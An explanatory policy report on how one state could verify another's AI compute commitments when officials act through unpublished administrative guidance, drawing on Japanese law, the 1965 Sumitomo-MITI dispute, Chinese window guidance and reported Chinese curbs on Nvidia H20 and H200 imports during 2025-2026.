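# Verifying international compute commitments when states regulate through unpublished administrative guidance

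## What compute commitments are and what it means to verify them

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres full of AI accelerators, which are chips, such as Nvidia's H200, designed for the calculations these models need. A compute commitment is a promise by one state to another about the amount, use, reporting, licensing or trade of that capacity. Verifying it means checking whether the state that made the promise is keeping it. This is difficult when officials regulate through private requests and case-by-case approvals rather than published rules.

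In a hypothetical example of the problem, Country A promises Country B that it will allow imports of B's accelerators. A's laws do not restrict them, and its customs service has posted no notice. Then officials call in the purchasing managers of A's largest cloud companies and tell them not to place orders. Over the next six months, orders fall close to zero.

B can read A's laws and find no apparent breach. It can also see its own exporters' order books and A's import statistics, and it may learn of the meeting if a manager talks to a journalist. But B did not hear what was said, and the exact words matter because "do not buy" and "look at domestic suppliers first" could lead to the same orders. Orders could also have stopped without any meeting, because the chips may cost too much, buyers may be waiting for a better model, or B's own export licences may carry terms that nobody likes.

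Chinese purchases of the H200 already raise this kind of question. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China "as they try to build out their own chip stack". "They" could mean companies choosing a supplier or officials choosing for them, and news reports since 2025 have described private instructions to Chinese buyers. The case resembles the invented one only in its evidence. China's conduct would be a breach only if China had promised to admit the chips.

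### Why chips

Selling a chip abroad may require an export licence from the seller's government and an import licence, or some less formal approval, from the buyer's government. According to Bessent, the H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Someone who knows only that few chips arrived cannot tell which government, if either, restricted the sales.

People who propose international AI commitments often focus on regulating chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone with access can copy a dataset or a trained model, and an engineer who knows an algorithm can reproduce it elsewhere. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, developers of the largest models need thousands of them, and the data centers that house them use a lot of electricity.

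Counting chips still leaves a good deal unknown. The work that a group of chips does is roughly

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time.

An H200 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format. Ten thousand such chips running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could count the chips but would need other evidence to learn how heavily they were used, for what, and by whom, since a company in one country can rent chips in another.

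### Four kinds of commitment

A cap limits a quantity. A state might promise to keep fewer than a million accelerators of a given speed on its territory, or to allow no training run above 10^27 operations. Verifying the limit on accelerators requires evidence for only the first two terms of the formula above, while verifying the limit on training requires evidence for all four.

A reporting duty requires a state to hand over information, such as a list each January of every data centre above 100 megawatts, with its owner and number of chips. Domestic law already has such duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A state can break a reporting duty by sending nothing, which the other side notices at once, or by sending a false list, which the other side can detect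 only if it has information of its own.

A promise about licensing covers how officials handle applications. A state could promise to decide every application for an accelerator within 60 days, or to treat buyers from one country no worse than buyers from another. A promise about trade, like the one in the opening case, covers the goods themselves. A state could promise that chips may enter or leave, or that a certain number will. The two kinds of promise overlap, but a state can easily exploit the gap between them. Its licensing office can approve every application it receives, on time and without favour, while a different ministry quietly asks companies not to apply.

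### Conduct and result

A state can make any of these promises as a commitment on conduct, meaning it will or will not act in a certain way, or as a commitment on result, meaning a measurable outcome will hold.

The United States and China have used both forms in their recent trade deals, though for minerals and coal rather than compute. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed export controls on rare earths. This commitment concerns conduct, so to check it, American officials would have to find out what Chinese licensing officers were doing. By September 2026 the American wording referred to shipments instead. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the stated goal as "ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate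 levels". This is closer to a result, but without a figure for "appropriate" nobody can say when China has reached it. The same American document gives a figure for coal: Chinese imports of at least 10 million tonnes from the United States in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone with port statistics could check that, but it is less certain that China promised it. The Korea Times reported that China "plans" to import the coal, while ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said China had agreed to do so.

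These cases bear on chips only by analogy, but the lesson about wording seems to carry over. If Country A promised not to restrict accelerators, Country B has to establish that the meeting took place and what the officials told the managers. If A instead promised that 100,000 accelerators a year would clear customs, B could count them and wouldn't need evidence of the meeting.

Under a promise of that second sort, A would be in breach even if its companies simply preferred domestic chips, and a government whose buyers are private firms may not want to guarantee what they will buy. Reaching 100,000 also would not prove good conduct, because A could do it by steering every order to one state-owned company and shutting out the rest. That would matter a great deal to B if it cared about who gets the chips.

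### From evidence to accusation

People often use "verification" for everything that happens between a promise and a penalty. It helps to keep four activities apart.

Monitoring means collecting observations, such as import statistics, satellite pictures of data centres, company filings and interviews. Verification means monitoring and then using the observations to assess how likely it is that the state is keeping its commitment. To judge compliance, a government or tribunal decides whether the facts amount to a breach. That decision also depends on the wording of the promise, so two governments can agree about what happened in the meeting and still disagree about whether A broke its word. Enforcement is the response to a breach, from a diplomatic protest to the withdrawal of a benefit. A government confident of a breach may still do nothing, for instance because an accusation would expose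 its informant.

Verification can fail in two ways. One side can miss a breach by the other, or it can falsely accuse the other of breaking a promise it has kept. Requiring more proof before making an accusation makes false accusations rarer but missed breaches more common, so reducing both requires better evidence.

Some arithmetic on the opening case makes this concrete; the numbers are invented. Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that A's officials are blocking purchases, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then orders collapse. B reckons that a collapse would follow in 90 per cent of cases where officials were blocking purchases, and in 40 per cent of cases where they were not, since weak demand is common enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

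1/4 × 0.90/0.40 = 0.56, which is a probability of 36 per cent.

So the collapse in orders still leaves B thinking that A is probably innocent. Suppose several managers then describe the meeting to reporters. B thinks such accounts would surface in half of the cases where officials were blocking purchases, and in 5 per cent of the cases where they were not. The odds that officials were blocking purchases rise tenfold, to 5.6, and the probability rises to 85 per cent. This assumes that the accounts are independent of the order figures. If a manager invented the meeting to explain away poor sales, or if all the reporters relied on one manager, B should raise its estimate by less.

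How sure B needs to be before accusing A depends on how much harm each error would do. Let q be the probability of a breach, F the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from a missed breach. Accusing A has an expected harm of (1 − q) × F, and keeping quiet has an expected harm of q × M, so accusing does less expected harm when q is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed breach would be three times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 25 per cent, and the collapse in orders is enough for B to accuse A. If a false accusation would be three times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 75 per cent, and B should wait for the managers. The low threshold might suit a breach of a cap on training, and the high one a few late licences.

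Unpublished rules make violations harder to detect because they leave less evidence for others to find. They also make it harder for a compliant state to clear itself, because it cannot produce a document to prove that it never gave a particular instruction.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. According to American officials, they had also reached two looser understandings.

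Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The details came with Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, creates a dialogue on the dangers and benefits of AI, sets the next exchange for November, and provides for a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

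The American counterpart is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, as quoted by The Korea Times, is close to the Chinese wording except that "SI", for "super intelligence", replaces "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use that name. None of the eight Chinese items records such an agreement. The name matters little, but it is an early example of two governments publishing different accounts of what they promised each other.

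The incident channel comes closer than anything else in the September texts to one of the four kinds of commitment. It looks like the beginnings of a duty to report, but it covers incidents rather than chips or data centres. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that stayed quiet about a serious failure could therefore claim that the event did not qualify, and the other government could not point to any text that showed otherwise.

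Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had already written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

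Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" on the technology, then said "we didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne reports him saying both that humans take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation" starts without a human. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target in a minor skirmish, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

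The Chinese account of Shenzhen is narrower. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own view of what they should do and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed on both in conversation, but an outsider would be relying on one side's word.

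The official texts contain no commitment on compute. None of the eight Chinese items in September mentions chips, computing capacity or data centres, and neither does the AI passage of the American fact sheet. The Korea Times and ABC News summaries of the fact sheet's other contents include no such commitment, nor does Xinhua's report from Shenzhen.

The fifth Chinese item, which extends the outcomes of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, comes closest. Those talks, in October 2025, prepared the deal that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea a few days later. The White House's list of Chinese commitments from that deal includes an end to retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers. The Chinese item does not specify which outcomes it extends. Even if this commitment is among them, it protects companies from reprisals, and China could honour it without letting in any accelerators. The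 fifth item also endorses tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods, but these are mostly non-sensitive products such as farm goods and holiday decorations, according to ABC News.

The agreements did not cover the chip rules. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced accelerators, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. BigGo Finance reported no breakthrough on export controls at the leaders' meeting.

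## Administrative guidance: what it is and why companies follow it

In the example of Country A, officials called in purchasing managers and told them not to order foreign chips. This is administrative guidance, which means requests or advice that officials use to steer companies without a formal legal order. Regulators in many countries use it, but much of the scholarship concerns Japan, where a 1993 statute defines the practice and is meant to restrain it.

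Article 2 of Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines administrative guidance as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which an administrative body seeks certain action or inaction from specified persons (government English version, Japanese Law Translation). The body must be acting within its duties and for an administrative aim. The request cannot be a "disposition", the Act's term for an exercise of public authority, such as an order or the refusal of a permit.

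Articles 32 to 36 require officials to rely on voluntary cooperation and forbid them to treat a company worse for refusing. If an applicant declines a request to change or withdraw an application, officials cannot keep pressing in a way that obstructs the applicant. They cannot force compliance by hinting at a licensing power that they lack or do not mean to use. They must tell the recipient what the guidance is for, what it asks and who is responsible for it, and put this in writing on request. Before giving the same guidance to many companies, they must publish guidelines.

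These rules leave much guidance unrecorded. Officials don't have to provide the written statement or publish the guidance if doing so would cause "extraordinary administrative inconvenience". The statement goes to the recipient of the guidance, so a foreign government has no right to it, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with a ministry might not ask for one. The Act's limits also do not apply to guidance from local governments, or to guidance whose express purpose is to collect information. A ministry could probably ask a cloud company how many accelerators it owned without having to give the company anything in writing.

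### Guidance and its neighbours

Unlike a regulation, which binds everyone it covers, guidance is addressed to particular recipients, who may refuse to follow it. The Japanese guidelines for groups of companies resemble regulations in that officials publish them and normally invite public comment first, but they are still guidance because each company can decline.

A published interpretation explains how an agency reads an existing law, while administrative guidance can ask for things that no law requires. A ministry that publishes its reading of "secure chip" and then sends a copy to one company with a covering note has arguably issued both. The term can be confusing because "guidance" in the United States usually means a general public statement about how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion, whereas the Japanese term covers requests to specified recipients.

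Licence conditions are binding because a company that breaks one can lose the licence. The difficult cases arise while an application is pending. Suppose an importer applies for 10,000 accelerators, and an official mentions that 5,000 would go through faster. The importer then submits a new form for 5,000. The licence limits the importer to that number, but the file shows only that the importer requested 5,000 and was approved for 5,000.

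Some letters to individual companies are as private as guidance but create a legal duty. For example, the US Commerce Department's "is-informed" letters tell a company that it needs a licence for a named export. A letter that only encouraged the company to consult the department before shipping would be guidance, but the company might not see much difference if the same office could impose the licence requirement a week later.

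The Japanese definition already includes advice, so the test is whether an official wants a particular result from a particular recipient. A minister who praises domestic chips in a speech is not giving guidance in this sense, but an official who calls a purchasing manager the next morning to ask whether she heard the speech probably is.

### Why companies comply

Some of the best evidence on why companies follow requests they could lawfully refuse comes from the United States. Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, company lawyers, executives and campaigners in eight areas of regulation in 2016 and 2017 for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found people by asking each interviewee for more names, which suits a little-studied subject but cannot show how common any reaction is. He studied general statements, most of them public, so his findings apply to private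 requests only by analogy, though the pressures he describes do not seem to depend on publication.

The strongest pressure to comply comes from an official's discretion over approvals that the company will need later. According to Parrillo, the pressure grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty of getting it, the cost of applying again after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay. A former Environmental Protection Agency official told him that carmakers do what the agency wants because they cannot ship a new model until the agency certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two, too short to sue over, is enough for a competitor to get ahead. Paper mills push back much harder because they can keep operating under an old emissions permit while the agency decides whether to renew it. This is one person's view of two very different industries, but it fits the idea that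 much of the pressure comes from the agency's ability to delay.

A simple calculation shows why nobody has to make a threat. Let C be the cost of following a request, V the value of the approvals that the company needs from the same officials, and p the amount by which the company thinks refusing would raise its chance of losing them. Complying is cheaper when

C < p × V.

As an invented example, a company would spend $15 million to comply with guidance, and it sees a 10 per cent chance that officials would respond to a refusal by withholding approvals worth $200 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company complies. Because the 10 per cent is the company's own estimate, officials who would never retaliate can still get compliance from a company that thinks they might.

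Companies that deal with a regulator repeatedly have even more reason to follow its guidance. American banks undergo regular examinations, often by more than one agency, under rules so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, so they want examiners to forgive the odd mistake. A former Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that a bank should never answer an examiner's question with "it was only guidance". Another interviewee thought a bank would give up a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million. Regulators can also support each other. In one case, an agency refused to let a bank grow until the bank had settled a dispute with another agency.

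Administrative guidance depends on officials knowing what companies do. From inspections, regular filings and licence applications, a ministry learns which companies have ignored a request and where they are vulnerable. Guidance is weaker where officials see little. By a common estimate, the United States has so few workplace-safety inspectors that they could visit each employer only about once in 70 years, and Parrillo found that most employers outside the largest firms felt less pressure to follow the safety agency's guidance. Large buyers of accelerators are more like closely supervised banks, at least where a ministry approves their imports or their power supply.

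Companies also face pressure from competitors, since a company that holds out can take business from those that comply, which gives them a reason to complain. According to Parrillo's interviewees, officials hesitate to grant one firm an exception because its rivals will protest or demand the same. Inside large companies, compliance officers, whose work depends on good relations with regulators, often argue for following guidance too.

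Companies also benefit from following guidance. A drug maker would rather learn that regulators dislike its trial design before it spends $100 million on the trial. Companies that comply may also get faster approval, a chance to be heard when the next rule is discussed, or cover for an arrangement they wanted anyway.

Parrillo concluded that officials who pressure companies in this way usually do not intend to coerce them. The pressure comes mainly from legislation that gives agencies control over approvals and inspections. Country B therefore could not tell from companies' obedience alone whether Country A's officials meant to give an order.

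### The dispute over Japan, and a steelmaker that refused

Scholars of Japan disagree about whether guidance there rested on companies' consent or on the power of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which supervised much of Japanese industry after the Second World War. Most of what follows about the dispute comes from Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*. They are far from neutral, since they argue that Japanese officials never had an interventionist industrial policy.

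Chalmers Johnson argued in his 1982 history of MITI that the ministry played a large part in directing Japan's growth. Companies needed foreign currency to buy imports, and Johnson considered MITI's control over that currency its most important instrument. Frank Upham, a legal scholar, argued that MITI could punish a company in one field for disobedience in another, with little interference from the courts.

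John Haley stressed that MITI's formal powers were weak. In most industries it could not legally order companies to comply, so it had to act informally. Michael Young, writing in 1984 about land-use disputes, treated guidance as a way for government to encourage settlements by consent. On these accounts, companies have more room to bargain, and a determined refusal should sometimes succeed.

Sumitomo Metals refused to follow MITI's guidance in 1965. Demand for steel was falling, and in July the six big steelmakers agreed to hold output to 90 per cent of its level in the half-year to March. Sumitomo had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted exports left out of the limits, but it accepted the plan for the time being. The companies took the plan to MITI, hoping that the ministry's backing would bind all six and protect them from antitrust charges. In November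 Sumitomo pulled out. It said it would sue after MITI told it to cut production to the level the other five wanted and threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces.

In the standard account, which Johnson and Upham share, the company gave in. Upham describes its president visiting the other steelmakers to promise cooperation. Miwa and Ramseyer went back to the newspapers of the time and found that MITI never carried out the threat. It allocated all the coal that Sumitomo needed to produce its quota. Sumitomo wanted to produce 10 per cent more than that and had two months' coal in reserve, so it could have covered the shortfall for

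2 months ÷ 0.10 = 20 months.

MITI would have had to cut the allocation by about a third to exhaust the reserve in six months. Sumitomo could then have imported pig iron instead, which needed no permission.

The two sides settled in January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its October-to-December quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry did not count the exports and took the other 33,000 tons off Sumitomo's next quota. In August the company said it would not observe any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended them that month.

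A Japanese business history, *1950年代住友金属工業の鋳鋼一貫企業化過程*, also describes a direct clash over the output figure MITI had set. It attributes the clash to Sumitomo's fast-rising market share and to competition among the big steelmakers. This fits the view that MITI was enforcing a bargain between companies more than a plan of its own. Who started such an arrangement can also matter legally, as it did when a trade panel considered Japanese chip exports in 1988.

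The newspaper evidence strongly suggests that Sumitomo did not simply surrender. The company did not win outright either, since it accepted limits on its domestic output for another seven months. Haley's view fits this case better than Johnson's. But Sumitomo was a large company with coal in its yards and customers abroad, and by 1963 about 92 per cent of Japan's imports by volume were free of restrictions, up from 44 per cent in 1960. A smaller company in the 1950s might have found MITI harder to resist. Okazaki (2017) takes a position between Haley's and Johnson's, arguing that industrial policy helped Japan to grow, partly because other actors constrained MITI and corrected its attempts to intervene too much.

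Later court decisions also went against officials, according to Miwa and Ramseyer. In 1985 Japan's Supreme Court held that cities could not withhold permits from developers who refused to follow their guidance. The mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, was convicted of a crime for denying water to a developer who would not contribute to local schools. Companies could not rely on guidance as a legal defense, either. When oil refiners fixed prices under MITI's supervision in the 1970s, courts convicted most of them, reasoning that they had been free to ignore the ministry's advice.

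A 1969 case is closer to the problem of compute commitments. Japan took part in COCOM, an unofficial arrangement among American allies to keep certain technology from communist countries. MITI refused to let a Japanese group ship equipment on COCOM's list to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai, and the Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal because the export statute did not authorise MITI to refuse on that ground. By analogy, a government that used its licensing office to carry out an informal promise about chips could lose in its own courts, if those courts were independent and a company was willing to sue.

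However, court cases come from companies that refused to follow guidance. A history based on litigation therefore leaves out the companies that complied quietly, and will tend to make guidance look weaker than it was.

### Window guidance in China

Window guidance is guidance given directly to firms. Central banks first used it with lenders. The name comes from Japan, where trade magazines printed the lending quotas that the central bank gave commercial banks. The People's Bank of China, China's central bank, has used the same method since the late 1990s, but its reports describe the guidance in more general terms.

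Formal penalties can back these requests. In early 2017, the central bank asked lenders to curb new loans. *PBOC Asks Banks to Curb New Loans* (Dong, 2017) cites a banker who said that banks adjusted their lending because the central bank was checking their capital and loan ratios. Banks that fell short would earn less interest on their reserves.

Researchers have looked for the effects of guidance in loan records. He and Wang (2013), in *Monetary Policy and Bank Lending in China*, used data on individual loans and found that official and market interest rates affected what borrowers paid but not how much they borrowed. Loan size depended instead on an implicit quota for total lending, which the central bank imposed through window guidance.

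Guidance of this kind may also be written down in a text that outsiders never see. Chinese agencies issue normative documents, which set general requirements without the status of a law or regulation, and some of these stay internal. *The Implementation of Central Bank Policy in China* (Habib, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites Document No. 48 of 2017, from the central bank's general administration department. It concerned stricter mortgage guidelines that banks received in March 2017 and the authorities did not publish. A document can also bind officials without formally binding companies, but it still affects companies whose applications those officials handle. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a study of American agencies, urges courts to treat binding officials and binding companies as separate effects.

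Habib and colleagues tested how banks responded to the mortgage guidelines. They compared October to December 2016 with March to May 2017, using 1,382 monthly observations of down payments and mortgage rates at 38 banks in 15 large cities. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at one group of banks with the change at another, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out.

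Banks owned by the central government raised the required down payment by 0.96 percentage points more than other banks, against an average requirement of 28.74 per cent. Ownership alone made no clear difference to mortgage rates. Centrally owned banks whose chief executives had worked at the central bank or the finance ministry responded most strongly, while banks owned by provinces or cities, with chief executives from other parts of government, responded least. The most responsive group had about a quarter of the branches in an average neighbourhood. Compared with a neighbourhood where the group had no branches, a quarter share reduced monthly house price growth by roughly one percentage point, against an average of 3 per cent, and reduced sales by 16.7 per cent and new listings by 11.5 per cent.

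This is good evidence that banks responded unevenly, but weaker evidence of how much the guidance achieved overall. The guidance went to the whole banking system, so the study had no unaffected banks to compare against, and its comparison cannot show any response that all banks shared. The central government was also pressing provinces and cities to slow house prices at the time, and these local measures may explain part of the difference between neighbourhoods. The study measured mortgage terms and housing market activity, but not total lending.

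State-owned companies may have a further reason to comply. Within five years, eight of the 15 chief executives at centrally owned banks had left for other posts, six of them within the central government's institutions. Only two of the 21 chief executives at provincial and city banks had left. An executive whose next job depends on the central government has a personal reason to take its requests seriously, even when they reduce the bank's profits.

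### What a verifier could find

The traces that guidance leaves depend on how officials give it and on what the company does next.

| Form of guidance | What it leaves behind | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for a group of companies, as in article 36 of the Japanese Act | A published text, unless officials invoke inconvenience | Anyone |
| Spoken request that the company asks to have in writing | A written statement | The company and the ministry |
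| Internal normative document | A text and a reference number | The ministry and the recipients |
| Spoken request to several companies | Private notes, possible press reports, orders that change at about the same time | The companies, reporters and trade statisticians |
| Suggestion during a licence application | An amended or withdrawn form | The applicant and the licensing office |
| Spoken request to one company, which complies | Perhaps nothing except a purchase that never happens | The people in the conversation |
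| No request, because the company anticipates what officials want | No instruction of any kind | Nobody |

Share prices can also provide evidence of unpublished guidance. Habib and colleagues found that shares in Chinese banks did worse than expected around 13 March 2017, when the unpublished mortgage guidelines went out. Investors seem to have learned enough about the guidelines to expect lower profits. Country B could likewise use a fall in a chip supplier's shares to decide which dates to check for an instruction, though the fall would not reveal the wording.

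B should also expect uneven compliance. One cloud company in A might keep buying foreign accelerators after officials asked companies to stop, because it has a different owner, a boss with different career prospects, or less need of the ministry's approval. Its purchases would therefore not show that officials had made no request. If the companies most dependent on the ministry stopped buying first, that pattern could help B detect a request.

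Refusals are the easiest cases to find. Sumitomo's dispute reached the newspapers because the company defied MITI in public. If it had agreed at the first meeting, reporters would have had little to write about. B is therefore likely to hear more about guidance that failed than about guidance that worked.

The hardest case is a company that anticipates what the ministry wants. If a purchasing manager in A never places an order because she already knows what the ministry would think, B could read every file and interview every official without finding an instruction. A would still have kept a promise not to tell companies what to buy.

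## Unpublished chip rules in China and the United States, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, officials in China and the United States gave companies unpublished instructions about AI accelerators. Chinese officials mostly told companies what to avoid buying, while American officials told them what they could not sell without a licence. Neither state had made a compute commitment, but the episodes show how much another government could have found out about the instructions.

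Almost everything known about the Chinese instructions comes from reporters' anonymous sources. American practice is based on published regulations, but the letters and licence files that apply them to individual companies are private.

### China's instructions on the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to fall within American export limits. It is slower than the company's best chips, but its fast memory suits inference (running a trained model). The United States effectively banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban that summer.

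Chinese authorities then sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks to discourage them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The full Bloomberg report, carried by Advisor Perspectives, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen unnamed people. They said the notices were most strongly worded about government and national security work but did not ban the chip. According to one of them, authorities used some of the notices to ask why the company bought H20s instead of local chips, whether it had to, and whether it had found security problems in them.

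Such questions collect information, and Japan's Administrative Procedure Act exempts information collection from its limits on guidance. But a purchasing manager who is asked them also learns that she may have to defend her next order.

Bloomberg did not say which authorities sent the letters. Neither the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, replied to its faxed questions. Nvidia answered that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", which neither confirms nor denies that the letters existed.

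By January 2026, a Reuters report carried by GDN Online described H20 sales as blocked in practice since about August. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had said that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. A request that recipients did not consider a ban therefore seems to have had the effect of one. Companies may have interpreted the letters more strictly than officials intended, or officials may have taken a stricter position later. One of Bloomberg's sources said that early talks about extending the guidance were already under way in August.

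Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, suggested to Bloomberg that the vagueness of the rules was useful to Beijing. In his view, the uncertainty pushed enough buyers towards the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to absorb all it could make, while leaving others free to buy H20s for the rest of their needs, which a clear ban would have prevented. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it would explain why officials asked questions instead of issuing an order.

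The next reported instruction was much more definite. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI models, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) attributes this to people who withheld their names because the decision was not public. Several companies had earlier indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the chips.

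The sourcing is no better than for the H20 letters, but the claim is easier to test because it identifies the regulator, a company, a product and a week. A government with access to Nvidia's order book could look for cancellations that week. For the H20, it would have to look for a gradual decline in orders from unidentified companies after letters of unknown date.

Reuters has also reported rules about what companies must buy. In November 2025, citing two unnamed sources, it described guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. In December, citing three, it reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new production capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. In both cases the state controls something the company needs, either money or permission to build. In the earlier inequality, C < p × V, V is large and an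 applicant that refuses can expect p to be close to one.

### The H200 instructions of January 2026

In mid-January 2026 the Trump administration formally allowed exports of the H200, a chip that Reuters said had roughly six times the performance of the H20. The same week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China, according to three people briefed on the matter. Officials also summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

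The sources did not know whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure, and said officials had given no reasons. Reuters could not establish whether the instruction covered existing orders. This mattered because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had not responded when Reuters published.

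Some corroboration came from The Information, a technology publication, which reported separately that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. A Reuters source also said officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities. But both outlets relied on unnamed people, who may have worked at the same few companies or heard the story from each other, so the two reports together are weaker evidence than they would be if the sources were known to be independent.

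The exceptions make it hard to classify the guidance as advice or a ban. In the invented case of Country A, Country B needed to know whether officials had said "do not buy" or "look at domestic suppliers first". "Not unless necessary" lies somewhere between them. It is advice if officials accept a company's own judgement of what is necessary, and a ban if they reject every claim of necessity. Even with a recording of the January meetings, B could not tell which it was, because that depends on what officials did with later requests.

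Customs agents clear goods for many importers, so an instruction to them can stop a shipment regardless of what the buyer thinks is necessary. Such an instruction also leaves more evidence for outsiders to find, since a foreign exporter will know if its goods are stuck at the border.

### From refusal to rationing

Chinese officials later began to let some H200s in. By July they had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that the companies could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models, The Information reported. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

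The first deliveries followed in August under import licences that officials granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and others said small quantities had come in by indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes. The industry ministry and the planning agency again did not respond to requests for comment.

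Nvidia's own figures give a rough check on the 600,000. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that shipments had since stopped. At the price of about $27,000 a chip that Reuters gave in January,

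$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips,

whereas 600,000 chips would have cost about $16 billion. Sales in other quarters, or chips that Nvidia had moved but not yet counted as sold, could account for some of the difference. Until someone explains it, the stockpile looks better established than its size.

The reports suggest that the "paucity of orders" Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned was not due to a lack of demand. Reuters described Chinese companies as wanting more chips than officials would let in. It also cited one person who said that a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. The high price does not show which government caused the shortage, since American limits also reduce supply. The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of China's role because they had reached its border and were waiting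 for its approval.

In September 2026 China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation chips they planned to buy, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cites two unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report or reach the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

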